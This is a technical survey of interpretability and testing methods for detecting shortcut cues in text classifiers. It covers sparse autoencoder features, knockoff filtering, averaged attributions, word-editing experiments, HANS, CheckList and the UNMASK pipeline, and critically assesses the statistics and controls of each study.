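Most developers lack the compute for checks like these. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study grammar, validating the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data.

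### Turning a corpus into a table of features

A sparse autoencoder offers a different route to cues that are not words. It is a small network trained on the internal activity of a language model. For each token, it turns the model's activity vector *x* into a much longer vector *a*, from which it tries to rebuild *x*:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

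Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$, where the second term keeps most entries of *a* at zero. Each entry is a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. A language model can label each feature after reading passages that do and do not activate it.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use such features to analyse text. They run every document through Llama 3.3 70B and record each feature's highest activation on any token. Reducing this to "present" or "absent" gives a table with a row for each document and a column for each of about 61,500 labelled features. All the usual word statistics then apply. The share of documents with a feature can be compared between two datasets, and pairs of features can be ranked by normalised PMI:

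$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when two features always occur together. If one feature is present in 5% of documents, another in 2%, and both in 1.5%, the value is 3.91/6.06, or about 0.65. Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs with a high value whose labels have dissimilar meanings, to skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

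In one test, researchers hid ten generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature counts recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts in ten random orders found the combinations for only some of the orders. However, 61,500 features form about 1.9 billion pairs to compare. Normalising does not solve the problem of rare events, because two features that each occur in only one document get a value of 1 if it is the same document.

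These counts describe the texts, and the model that processes the texts can be different from the one under investigation. The counts are evidence about correlations in the data, like PMI for words, so researchers still have to check whether a trained model learned those correlations.

Jiang and colleagues did so for Tulu-3, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt co-occurred with features for "hope" in the response. Those responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tulu-3's developers had given as a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn the phrase.

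Further comparisons suggested five properties of a prompt that might trigger the phrase. The researchers gave Tulu-3 new prompts that varied these properties. The model had learned to produce the phrase, mainly in answer to problems with several parts and a named or described character. It sometimes also produced the phrase when prompts like these asked programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different chat model built on the same base model, never produced it.

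This is good evidence that the correlation affected Tulu-3, because the researchers changed the prompts and watched the output. Counting phrases would probably have revealed the fixed wording in the responses, but would have been much less likely to reveal the triggers, since no particular words mark a problem that has several parts and a character.

### What a feature's label leaves out

A label like "problem with a character" is only a guess about what activates a feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They chose the features with a common method, which compares each feature's activity on written-out reasoning with its activity on ordinary web text and keeps the features with the largest difference. Written-out reasoning also contains many words like "wait"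 and "let", so the method would also keep a feature that responds only to such words.

For each of the top 100 features, they took the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features responded. These include features with a *d* of only 0.2, which could respond much more strongly to something other than the inserted tokens. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 23% to 66% of features had a *d* of at least 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

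For 248 of the features that did not respond, a language model guessed what each one detected, then tried to write ordinary text that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. It succeeded at both for every feature, so none counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Because none passed, it is hard to tell how strict the test is. A determined search might find such counterexamples for almost any feature, including a useful one.

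Ma and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the preference for words. Suppose a model's activity during reasoning has one component of size *b* along a single direction, for a word like "wait", and another of typical size *b* spread at random over *m* other directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. The penalty λ in effect shrinks every entry by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 0.2*b*, the entry for the word shrinks by only a tenth. The other entries each have a typical size of $b/\sqrt m$, which for *m* = 900 is 0.033*b*, a third of the cutoff, so nearly all of them become zero. By the theorem, the share of the spread-out component that survives, measured by squared length, is at most 48% for *m* = 100 and 0.3% for *m* = 900.

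The calculation assumes a fixed and ideal set of directions, whereas a real autoencoder learns its own, but it still gives a reason to doubt that features will routinely capture abstract shortcuts. Word overlap can involve any words, so a sparse description may break it up. If the shortcut is a word, a feature that responds to that word is not a problem, but a word count would take less computation.

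### Separating features from chance

With tens of thousands of features, many will be associated with a label by accident. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the label. A logistic regression then predicts the label from originals and copies together, and each feature gets the statistic

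$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ its copy's. If a feature adds nothing, it should lose to its copy as often as it wins. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The procedure keeps features with $W_j$ of at least τ, where τ is the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

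Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from SST-2. With *q* at 10%, the procedure kept 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored lower than their copies by the same margin. The procedure's guarantee holds under any dependence between features, unlike the standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee.

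The guarantee depends on realistic copies. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, so they are almost never exactly zero, but a sparse feature is zero most of the time. One of his top ten features is active in only 5% of sentences. Such a copy is easy to tell from the original, so the true error rate could be above 10%.

He also overinterprets the features that failed. A feature can fail because 4,096 sentences are too few to detect its effect, so failure doesn't establish his conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. He describes the features with the most negative values as misleading patterns, but features that add nothing are expected to have negative values under this method.

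Knockoffs filter out correlations that arise by chance in sampling, but not spurious correlations, which is the more important limit for someone looking for shortcuts. A feature for ratings in film reviews would pass the test easily, because ratings correlate with the labels. The test also doesn't involve the model's output, so it can't show that the model uses a feature.

### Averaging scores for internal features

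Xie and Al-Moubayed compared features' attribution scores with their effects on the model. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict sentiment in SST-2 from the features of GPT-2 Small, and computed the features' SHAP scores for each classifier. They then switched off single features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For each of 100 sentences, they tested the features that ranked in the top 20 either by their score in that sentence or by their average score over 2,000 sentences.

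The table gives the average rank correlation between each of the two kinds of score and the measured effects. "Size" ignores signs, and "direction" keeps them.

| Classifier and features tested | Size: per sentence | Size: averaged | Direction: per sentence | Direction: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | .41 | −.27 | .14 | −.16 |
| Linear, active only | .20 | .29 | .14 | −.31 |
| Network, all | .35 | −.22 | .10 | −.24 |
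| Network, active only | .08 | .37 | .09 | −.44 |

When all features are included, scores for the individual sentence seem to predict the size of the effect of switching off a feature far better than corpus averages do. But many features with a high average are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing, so the averages predict effects that don't occur. Among active features, sentence scores predict no better than averages for the linear classifier, and worse for the network. An average can therefore be a reasonable guide to which features matter when they are present.

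The averages do much worse on direction, with or without the control. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. The scores for individual sentences also do poorly, with correlations of only .09 to .14. Some of the mismatch must arise because SHAP explains the added classifier, while the test measures GPT-2 itself.

The averages fail for the linear classifier largely because of arithmetic. In any linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from its background average. These distances cancel in the signed mean that Xie and Al-Moubayed used, leaving the coefficient times the difference between the feature's averages in two random samples from the same dataset. The sign of that difference depends mostly on which 100 sentences were in the background. Consistent with this, in a separate test on 116 features, the classifier's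 plain coefficients predicted direction with a correlation of .41, compared with −.05 for the averaged scores. Averaging only over the sentences where a feature is active would avoid most of the problem, since its activity there is usually above the background average.

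## Do the words found this way change predictions when edited?

Anyone who can run a model can test a suspected word by adding it to some texts or removing it from others. If the model relies on the word, its outputs should change. Few studies have done this with words found by combining attributions over a corpus. The earliest study covered here is also the most careful, because it included control edits.

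### Question words that steer the answer

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined a model that answers questions about images. They applied integrated gradients to the words of each question, with an empty question as the baseline, and counted how often each word had the highest attribution. They then deleted every word except those that most often ranked first and measured the model's accuracy.

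With only the word "color" left in the questions, the model kept more than half of its original 61.1% accuracy, or at least 30.6%. With empty questions it kept 44.3% of that accuracy, or about 27%, since the image alone often suggests a likely answer. The word "color" therefore adds 3.5 points or somewhat more, while the full question adds 34. The whole gain comes from questions that mention colour, because all the others become empty. A person who saw only the word "color" would also name a colour, so this is hardly a shortcut.

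The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the model uses such words to decide what type of answer to give, such as a number or a colour, and then picks an answer of that type to suit the image. If so, the same words should mislead the model when they appear in an unrelated phrase put before the question. They wrote three such prefixes, and three control prefixes from words with low attributions.

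| Prefix | Words in it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | high-ranking | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | high-ranking | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | high-ranking | 31.7% |
| All three of these | high-ranking | 19.0% |
| "tell me" | control | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | control | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | control | 49.8% |
| All three of these | control | 46.9% |

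In the rows for all three prefixes, a question presumably counts as correct only if the model gets it right with each of them. The comparison between single prefixes is easier to interpret. "Answer this for me" lowers accuracy by 11 points although it asks for nothing new, so any unfamiliar opening hurts accuracy somewhat. "In not many words", which has the same number of words, lowers it by 29. The researchers wrote the prefixes by hand and tried only three of each kind, but every control lowers accuracy far less than any of the other prefixes.

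They also tested words from the bottom of the ranking. When they replaced the subject of a question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "tweet", the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It also still answered "very" when they asked how "spherical" a building's bricks were instead of how "symmetrical".

A program that answers questions about tables gave similar results. It turns each question into a series of operations, and the researchers looked for words that triggered the wrong ones. Four phrases containing such words, placed before or after the question, reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two control phrases reduced it only to 27.1%. Four phrases give the program more chances to fail than two, but two of the four alone reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

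The attributions also showed that this program relied on the order of table rows. It answered the question of which nation won the most gold medals with the operation "first", which picks the top row. This works only because medal tables usually list the winner first. The program's accuracy fell to 23% on tables with altered contents and row order.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict which misleading sentences, when added to a paragraph, would fool a model that answers questions about it. Among 1,000 cases, the added sentence fooled the model 37% of the time if it lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 60% of the time otherwise. But a sentence that repeats more of the question may be more misleading regardless of the attributions. A comparison with sentences that lacked low-attribution nouns would have separated the effect of attribution from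 the effect of repetition.

Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, repeated the prefix test on questions about photographs taken by blind people. He computed each word's total and average attribution on one model, then tried phrases on two others to see whether the words affected those models too. In one example, adding "many" changed the answer from "yellow" to "1". This is spurious reliance in the strict sense, because "many" signals a number in "how many" but not in "in not many words".

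Halbe's results also suggest that how much the phrases differ in effect varies by model. "Answer this for me", one of the controls from 2018, reduced the accuracy of the model Pythia from 53% to 46.3%, and "in not many words" reduced it to 42.3%. Pythia's accuracy with an empty question is 35.4%, so the two phrases removed 38% and 61% of the accuracy that the question contributes, compared with 33% and 84% for the model from 2018. Halbe included no controls of his own, so it is unclear how much of Pythia's loss of accuracy comes from the particular words.

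### Insults and identity terms

Ebert and colleagues, whose clusters revealed the ratings in film reviews, ran a larger editing test on their toxicity classifier. They averaged the gradient norm over all toxic training comments, keeping only each comment's five highest scores, and took the ten words with the highest averages. For comparison, they used a published list of 13 identity terms, such as "gay", "muslim" and "white", and the ten words with the highest PMI with the toxic label. The gradient and PMI lists exclude words with fewer than 20 occurrences.

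Each word was inserted at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic test comments and replaced with the mask token wherever it occurred in 8,858 toxic ones. The table gives the average change in the probability of "toxic", with the standard deviation across words in brackets.

| Source of the words | Rise when inserted | Fall when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average attribution | .41 (.08) | .34 (.08) |
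| Highest PMI with "toxic" | .31 (.19) | .22 (.10) |
| Published identity terms | .06 (.08) | .12 (.15) |

This is good evidence that the averages find words with a large effect, particularly since the words came from the training data and the edits used test data. The advantage over PMI is less impressive given which words are on each list. The lists share five of their ten words, all vulgar, so the difference of .10 between them must come from the other five on each, which differ by .20 on average. The attribution list adds "stupid", "idiot" and three swear words, while the PMI list adds words like "nipple" and "lick", which a competent classifier should react to less because they have innocent uses.

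These results are not evidence of a shortcut, because adding "idiot" to a polite comment often turns it into an insult, so the correct label changes and the probability of "toxic" should rise. An edit would expose spurious reliance only if the comment stayed harmless, for example because it quotes an insult in order to complain about it. The test therefore measures only how well an average finds influential words.

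Adding an identity term such as "muslim", by contrast, usually leaves a harmless comment harmless, so even a moderate rise in the predicted probability of toxicity would be a problem. Ebert and colleagues conclude from the mean rise of .06 that the classifier does not seem sensitive to the list, but that mean covers 13 words. With a standard deviation of .08, one term could raise the probability by as much as .34 while the other twelve raised it by about .04 each. The list includes "gay", and the same classifier called a comment defending gay people toxic.

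Such differences between identity terms do occur. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets labelled for either hate speech or abuse in general. They computed the average SHAP score of "women" and "Muslims" in hateful test sentences, then measured how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups.

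| Training data and label | "Women": SHAP | "Women": wrongly flagged | "Muslims": SHAP | "Muslims": wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | .36 | .02 | .84 | .78 |
| Founta, abuse | −.07 | .02 | .39 | .78 |
| Davidson, hate | .01 | .02 | .89 | .78 |
| Davidson, abuse | .42 | .31 | .37 | .22 |
| Vidgen, hate | .89 | .36 | .95 | .82 |
| Vidgen, abuse | .66 | .42 | .75 | .96 |

Three of the classifiers flagged 2% of the harmless sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims, so the mean of 40% is far from the rate for either group.

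Balkır and colleagues rightly warn against relying on the exact SHAP average, since classifiers with nearly equal averages for "Muslims", .39 and .37, had error rates of .78 and .22. The averages are still somewhat informative. For "women", the three classifiers with the lowest SHAP averages were also the three that almost never flagged a harmless sentence. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average of about zero in a classifier that flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

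They suggest replacing the single score with two. Necessity is how often the prediction changes when the word is replaced, and sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when the word remains and the text around it changes. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a good hate speech classifier, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient. The two classifiers that SHAP could not separate had sufficiency scores of .82 and .41 for "Muslims". Sufficiency is more relevant for finding shortcuts, since a model with a shortcut reacts to the cue whatever surrounds it.

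### Essays without their unimportant words

If a model relies on only a few words, deleting the others should barely change its predictions. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested this on three models that score school essays. They ranked the words in each essay by integrated gradients for that essay, not by corpus averages, and deleted them starting with the lowest-ranked.

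The model built on BERT kept 95% of its agreement with human graders after losing one word in four. The scores of a memory network changed by less than 1% after it lost 40% of the words. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, deleting a similar number of words had lowered the memory network's scores by 20%, which suggests that the ranking identified words the model could do without. The ranking for BERT is more doubtful. It used a vector of zeros as the baseline, which did badly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, and most of the attribution fell on special tokens.

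Shuffling the sentences of an essay changed the scores by 10%, 2% and 3% in the three models, and about half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling the words had similar effects. Two experienced graders who saw a sample of shuffled and shortened essays agreed that the scores should fall, often because they could no longer understand the text. Singla and colleagues conclude that the models treat an essay as a bag of words. A ranking of words could not have revealed this serious flaw.

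They found the opposite problem as well. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one topic raised the score that one model gave every essay, by half the scale on average. They found this phrase by a gradient search over the vocabulary. Once inserted, such triggers had attribution scores about three times as high as ordinary words, so attribution could flag them in a text. But many of the triggers were archaic or rare words, such as "yawing" and "tallet", so an average over ordinary essays would probably miss them, especially if it left out words below a minimum count.

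Larger models seem more sensitive to word order. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a test in which Gemma-3-27b-it, an open-weight model, rated answers to questions. Its average rating fell from 82.9 to 32.9 when the organisers shuffled the words of the answers or substituted unrelated material. The lower average combines both edits, so the effect of shuffling alone is uncertain.

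### How much attribution adds to a test

The effect of editing a high-scoring word is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of editing other words. Chen and Besenk (2026) made this comparison in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should not change the correct output, and counts a failure if the model's output changes.

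They fine-tuned four classifiers of up to about 500 million parameters on each of three tasks: sentiment in SST-2, the topic of news stories, and whether a report on GitHub, a website for software projects, describes a bug, a request or a question. They chose a word in each text, either at random or by its attribution, then deleted it or had a language model rewrite the text to remove or weaken the word, for example by changing "superb" to "good". In other tests, they inserted misleading words.

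A filter then removed invalid edits. It kept an edit only if one model assigned at least a small probability to the old and new versions implying each other, and another model scored the new version as not much less predictable than the old. After filtering, rewriting the highest-scoring word changed the prediction in 4.63% of cases, about 18% more often than rewriting a random word (3.91%). This gain was fairly consistent across models and tasks, but small. For inserted words there was no clear gain (2.76% against 2.67%).

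Chen and Besenk's main result, 2.3 times as many failures as simpler methods, comes more from the language model's rewriting than from attribution. Averaged over words chosen by attribution and words chosen at random, rewriting caused failures in 4.27% of cases and plain deletion in 1.48%. Attribution also had an advantage, because Chen and Besenk chose occlusion, the method that did best in a deletion test. Occlusion scores a word by how much the output changes when a placeholder replaces it, so it should be good at choosing words to remove.

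Some of the failures look like real shortcuts. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. AFP was also among the keywords that Rönnqvist and colleagues found by averaging attributions over web pages, so two quite different methods led to the same kind of cue. In the software reports, "bug" is a sensible cue that a model should not need, but removing it could change the prediction even when the rest of the text plainly described an error.

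These are individual examples, chosen using scores from single texts. Chen and Besenk sorted 2,320 failures by part of speech and found that nouns and names made up nearly half. They could have ranked words by measured effect, dividing each word's failures by the number of times they edited it, and compared that ranking with one based on average attribution.

### When the edit makes the text strange

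All of these tests can produce texts that nobody would write. When Chen and Besenk deleted the highest-scoring word from SST-2 sentences, one classifier's prediction changed in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after the filter. The filter also discards some good edits, but most of the apparent failures probably came from sentences that were broken or no longer expressed their original opinion. People judged a sample of the edits as follows.

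| Edit | Keeps the correct label | Reads fluently |
|---|---|---|
| Language model removes or weakens a word | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| Language model inserts a word | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Plain deletion | 73.7% | 43.5% |
| Word added at the start | 81.1% | 42.1% |
| Word inserted at random | 81.0% | 21.7% |

Ebert and colleagues inserted their words at random positions, the method that produces the least fluent text. They argue that this does not matter for Wikipedia comments because many are ungrammatical anyway. That may be right, but they did not insert ordinary words for comparison, so part of each rise could come from disrupting the text.

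Even a careful filter lets some bad edits through. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The new sentence passes both of their thresholds, although many readers would call it negative. The same problem occurs in tests of graders built on large language models. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that swapping in synonyms harmed one such grader more than typing errors did. In some cases the synonym had changed the meaning of the student's answer, so the grader may have been right to mark it wrong. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes a test with random character errors, which it treats as a worst case because human spelling mistakes follow patterns.

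Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* why text unlike the training data distorts the results. A classifier that never saw gaps in its training texts has not learned how to respond to them, so its output depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random seed.

Researchers removed random words from texts in five different ways and measured how much accuracy fell. On SST-2, BERT lost up to 10.5 points more when zeros replaced the removed words' vectors than when the mask token did. The same words were missing in both cases, so the difference comes from how they were removed. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with a setting that makes the model ignore the removed positions. Deleting words outright reduced accuracy more, by up to 4.7 points on SST-2 with RoBERTa.

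Their remedy is to add copies of the training texts with most of the words removed and the original labels kept. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how important words appeared to be. On BoolQ, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered the model's confidence by 56 points after ordinary training, but by only 32 after the new training. Much of the 56-point drop may therefore have occurred because the input was unfamiliar.

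This does not help someone who has to examine a finished model, because retraining produces a different model. Training a model to predict the label from a few remaining words might even make it rely more on single words.

Balkır and colleagues use a language model to fill the gaps with new text. They trained it only on harmless comments, since a model trained on all comments might fill the gap beside "Muslims" with abuse, and the classifier would then be right to flag the result. The quality of the new text was mixed and tended to get worse as the number of gaps increased.

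Mudrakarta and colleagues used an easier safeguard: they made the same kind of edit with low-scoring words as controls and compared the effects. If the controls match the high-scoring words in length, position and frequency, both sets of edited texts should be about equally strange, and the difference between the two effects estimates the effect of the words themselves. For "in not many words" and "answer this for me", that difference is 17 of the 29 points. Controls cannot help when the edit changes the correct answer, as inserting "idiot" does, so someone must still check the labels of the edited texts.

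## Designed probes compared with discovery over a whole dataset

Most of the editing tests covered so far started from words near the top of a ranking. A researcher can also start from a guess about how a model goes wrong, and write inputs on which the model should make a mistake if the guess is right. A designed probe like this doesn't require attributions or access to the training data, and the guess doesn't have to be about a word.

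### Probes that start from a named hypothesis

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS to test three guesses about which heuristics natural language inference models use. Each heuristic often gives the right answer, and the second and third are each a special case of the one before it in the table.

| Heuristic | A premise supposedly entails | Premise and hypothesis where this fails |
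|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

MNLI's training data gave good reason to suspect that models rely on word overlap. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation and still predict entailment from overlap in other pairs.

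HANS consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates, and the heuristics give the wrong answer for half of them. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it correctly classified at least 95% of the entailment pairs for each heuristic, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailment pairs, where guessing would score 50%. It misclassified every pair in which the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

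McCoy and colleagues also gave the test to people to check whether it was too hard. Average accuracy was 97% for three linguists and 76% for 95 crowd workers. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

HANS detects a shortcut that word rankings miss, but its sentences are short and artificial. A model may rely on overlap less in ordinary text, as Han and colleagues' influence scores suggested. A model's HANS score also depends heavily on the training run. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI with three random seeds, accuracy on the overlap pairs that are not entailments averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. RoBERTa averaged 80.5% on the same pairs.

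A probe also becomes less useful once a developer trains on it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some templates out of the added pairs, BERT still learned to reject pairs that swapped the subject and object, but it failed on passive sentences. If the only passives in the added pairs were entailments, it labeled all the non-entailed passives as entailments too. If the only passives were non-entailments, it rejected all the entailed ones. A high score after such training may therefore reflect familiarity with the templates more than the skill the probe was meant to test.

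Researchers still use HANS to test larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to measure a blind spot in Llama-2-7B. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS as the key measure of reliance on shallow heuristics.

### A checklist of capabilities

HANS tests one family of shortcuts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method for inventing many smaller tests. A developer goes through a list of capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. The first type uses simple sentences with known answers. The second is an invariance test. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in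 the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Templates with slots for a negation, a verb and a noun turn one sentence, such as "I didn't love the food", into hundreds.

The table shows how often three commercial sentiment services from 2019 and two models trained on SST-2 failed some of these tests, in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
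|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 sentences that contain a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%, presumably because other words in those sentences usually indicated the correct label. Word scores would not have helped much either, because "awful" should score highly in a sentiment classifier, and the fault is in how the model handles the "wasn't" that follows.

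Another test, closer to a search for a shortcut, used Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the first word and the names in a question and had a language model fill in the rest. For example, a question about getting a US visa if Donald Trump is elected became "Will the US accept Donald Trump?". BERT still classified 30.0% of such pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa 32.8%, which suggests that the models rely too much on shared names.

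A failed test doesn't always identify a shortcut. A model may get "The food is not poor" wrong because it relies on the word "poor", or because it has never learned what negation does to a negative word. A failure rate on templates also doesn't measure how often such sentences occur in practice.

The more basic limit is that somebody has to think of each test. In one study, 18 practitioners each had two hours to test a BERT model on question pairs. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating. Those who received only the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs, and adding the templates raised these figures to 13.5 and 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from telling people which capabilities to test. The team behind Microsoft's service had already tested it extensively, but found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour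 session. They also tested things Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as opinions in hashtags like "#IHateYou".

Nothing on the list would prompt a developer to test numeric ratings in film reviews, the names of news agencies or comments that begin "redirect talk:". Corpus statistics had revealed all three. Passing a designed test is also weak evidence that a model is free of the problem being tested. All three commercial services correctly treated "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that this shows only that they were not unfair enough to fail a simple test.

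### Letting a language model propose the patterns

UNMASK, the program by Ravuru and Srivastava whose odds ratios appeared at the start, is meant to combine the broad coverage of corpus statistics with the direct test that an edit provides. It does not use attributions.

UNMASK first shows GPT-4o small batches of training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns that should not matter for the task. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false. One pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, and another checks whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. UNMASK can therefore look for combinations and lengths as well as single words, but not for shortcuts that depend on topic or tone.

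GPT-4o generated 625 candidate patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The program then applied its statistical tests, ranked the patterns that passed using a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and selected ten.

The next stages examine the classifier. A screen takes the texts where a pattern is present but the true label is not the one it usually accompanies, and checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python line confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label of the new text without being told what it should be. For each accepted rewrite $x'$ of an example $x$, the effect on the pattern's label $y$ is

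$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x)$$

UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. A full run on MNLI costs about $9.50 in language model fees.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, but some of these patterns are variants of the same shortcut. Three of the ten are versions of word overlap, six involve negation or absolute words such as "never" and "always", and one is a hypothesis much longer than its premise. Researchers had already described all three kinds of shortcut, and GPT-4o was probably trained on their papers. Finding them again shows that the later stages work on known shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence that UNMASK would find one that nobody has described.

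### How far the edits can be trusted

The tenth pattern, which has the odds ratio of 10.01, pairs words like "always" with words like "never". Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The test had only 27 pairs of original and rewritten examples. The average shift was −7.4 points, larger than the −6.7 and −6.8 points of two patterns that did count as used by BERT, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −17 to +2 points. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power, its chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, at 0.34. That figure fits a significance level of 0.05. At the stricter 0.01 that UNMASK requires, the power would be about 0.13. Both models had also passed the earlier screen for this pattern. The result is best read as undecided, and about 120 pairs would have given a reasonable chance of settling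 it.

The positive results could be inflated, because some rewrites may have changed the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI rewrites and judged that 45 kept their correct label, while the other five drifted towards neutral. If one rewrite in ten stops being an entailment, even a perfect classifier's average probability of entailment would fall by up to 10 points, compared with the measured shifts of 11 to 15 points for the overlap patterns. The five failures were borderline, so the true distortion is probably smaller, but there were no control rewrites to measure it.

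RoBERTa provides a partial control because it was tested on the same rewrites as BERT. For three of the negation patterns, the rewrites shifted BERT's results by 7 to 10 points and RoBERTa's by less than 3. If the rewrites had changed the correct labels, both models should have been affected, so BERT's reliance on these patterns is fairly well established.

Some rewrites also leave the cue in place. In the one MNLI rewrite that the paper prints in full, the original hypothesis says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take a certain form, and the rewrite says that they "cannot" use it. The program records the negation as removed because the list of 21 negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that reacts to negation in general would also react to the new sentence, so the measured effect would be too small.

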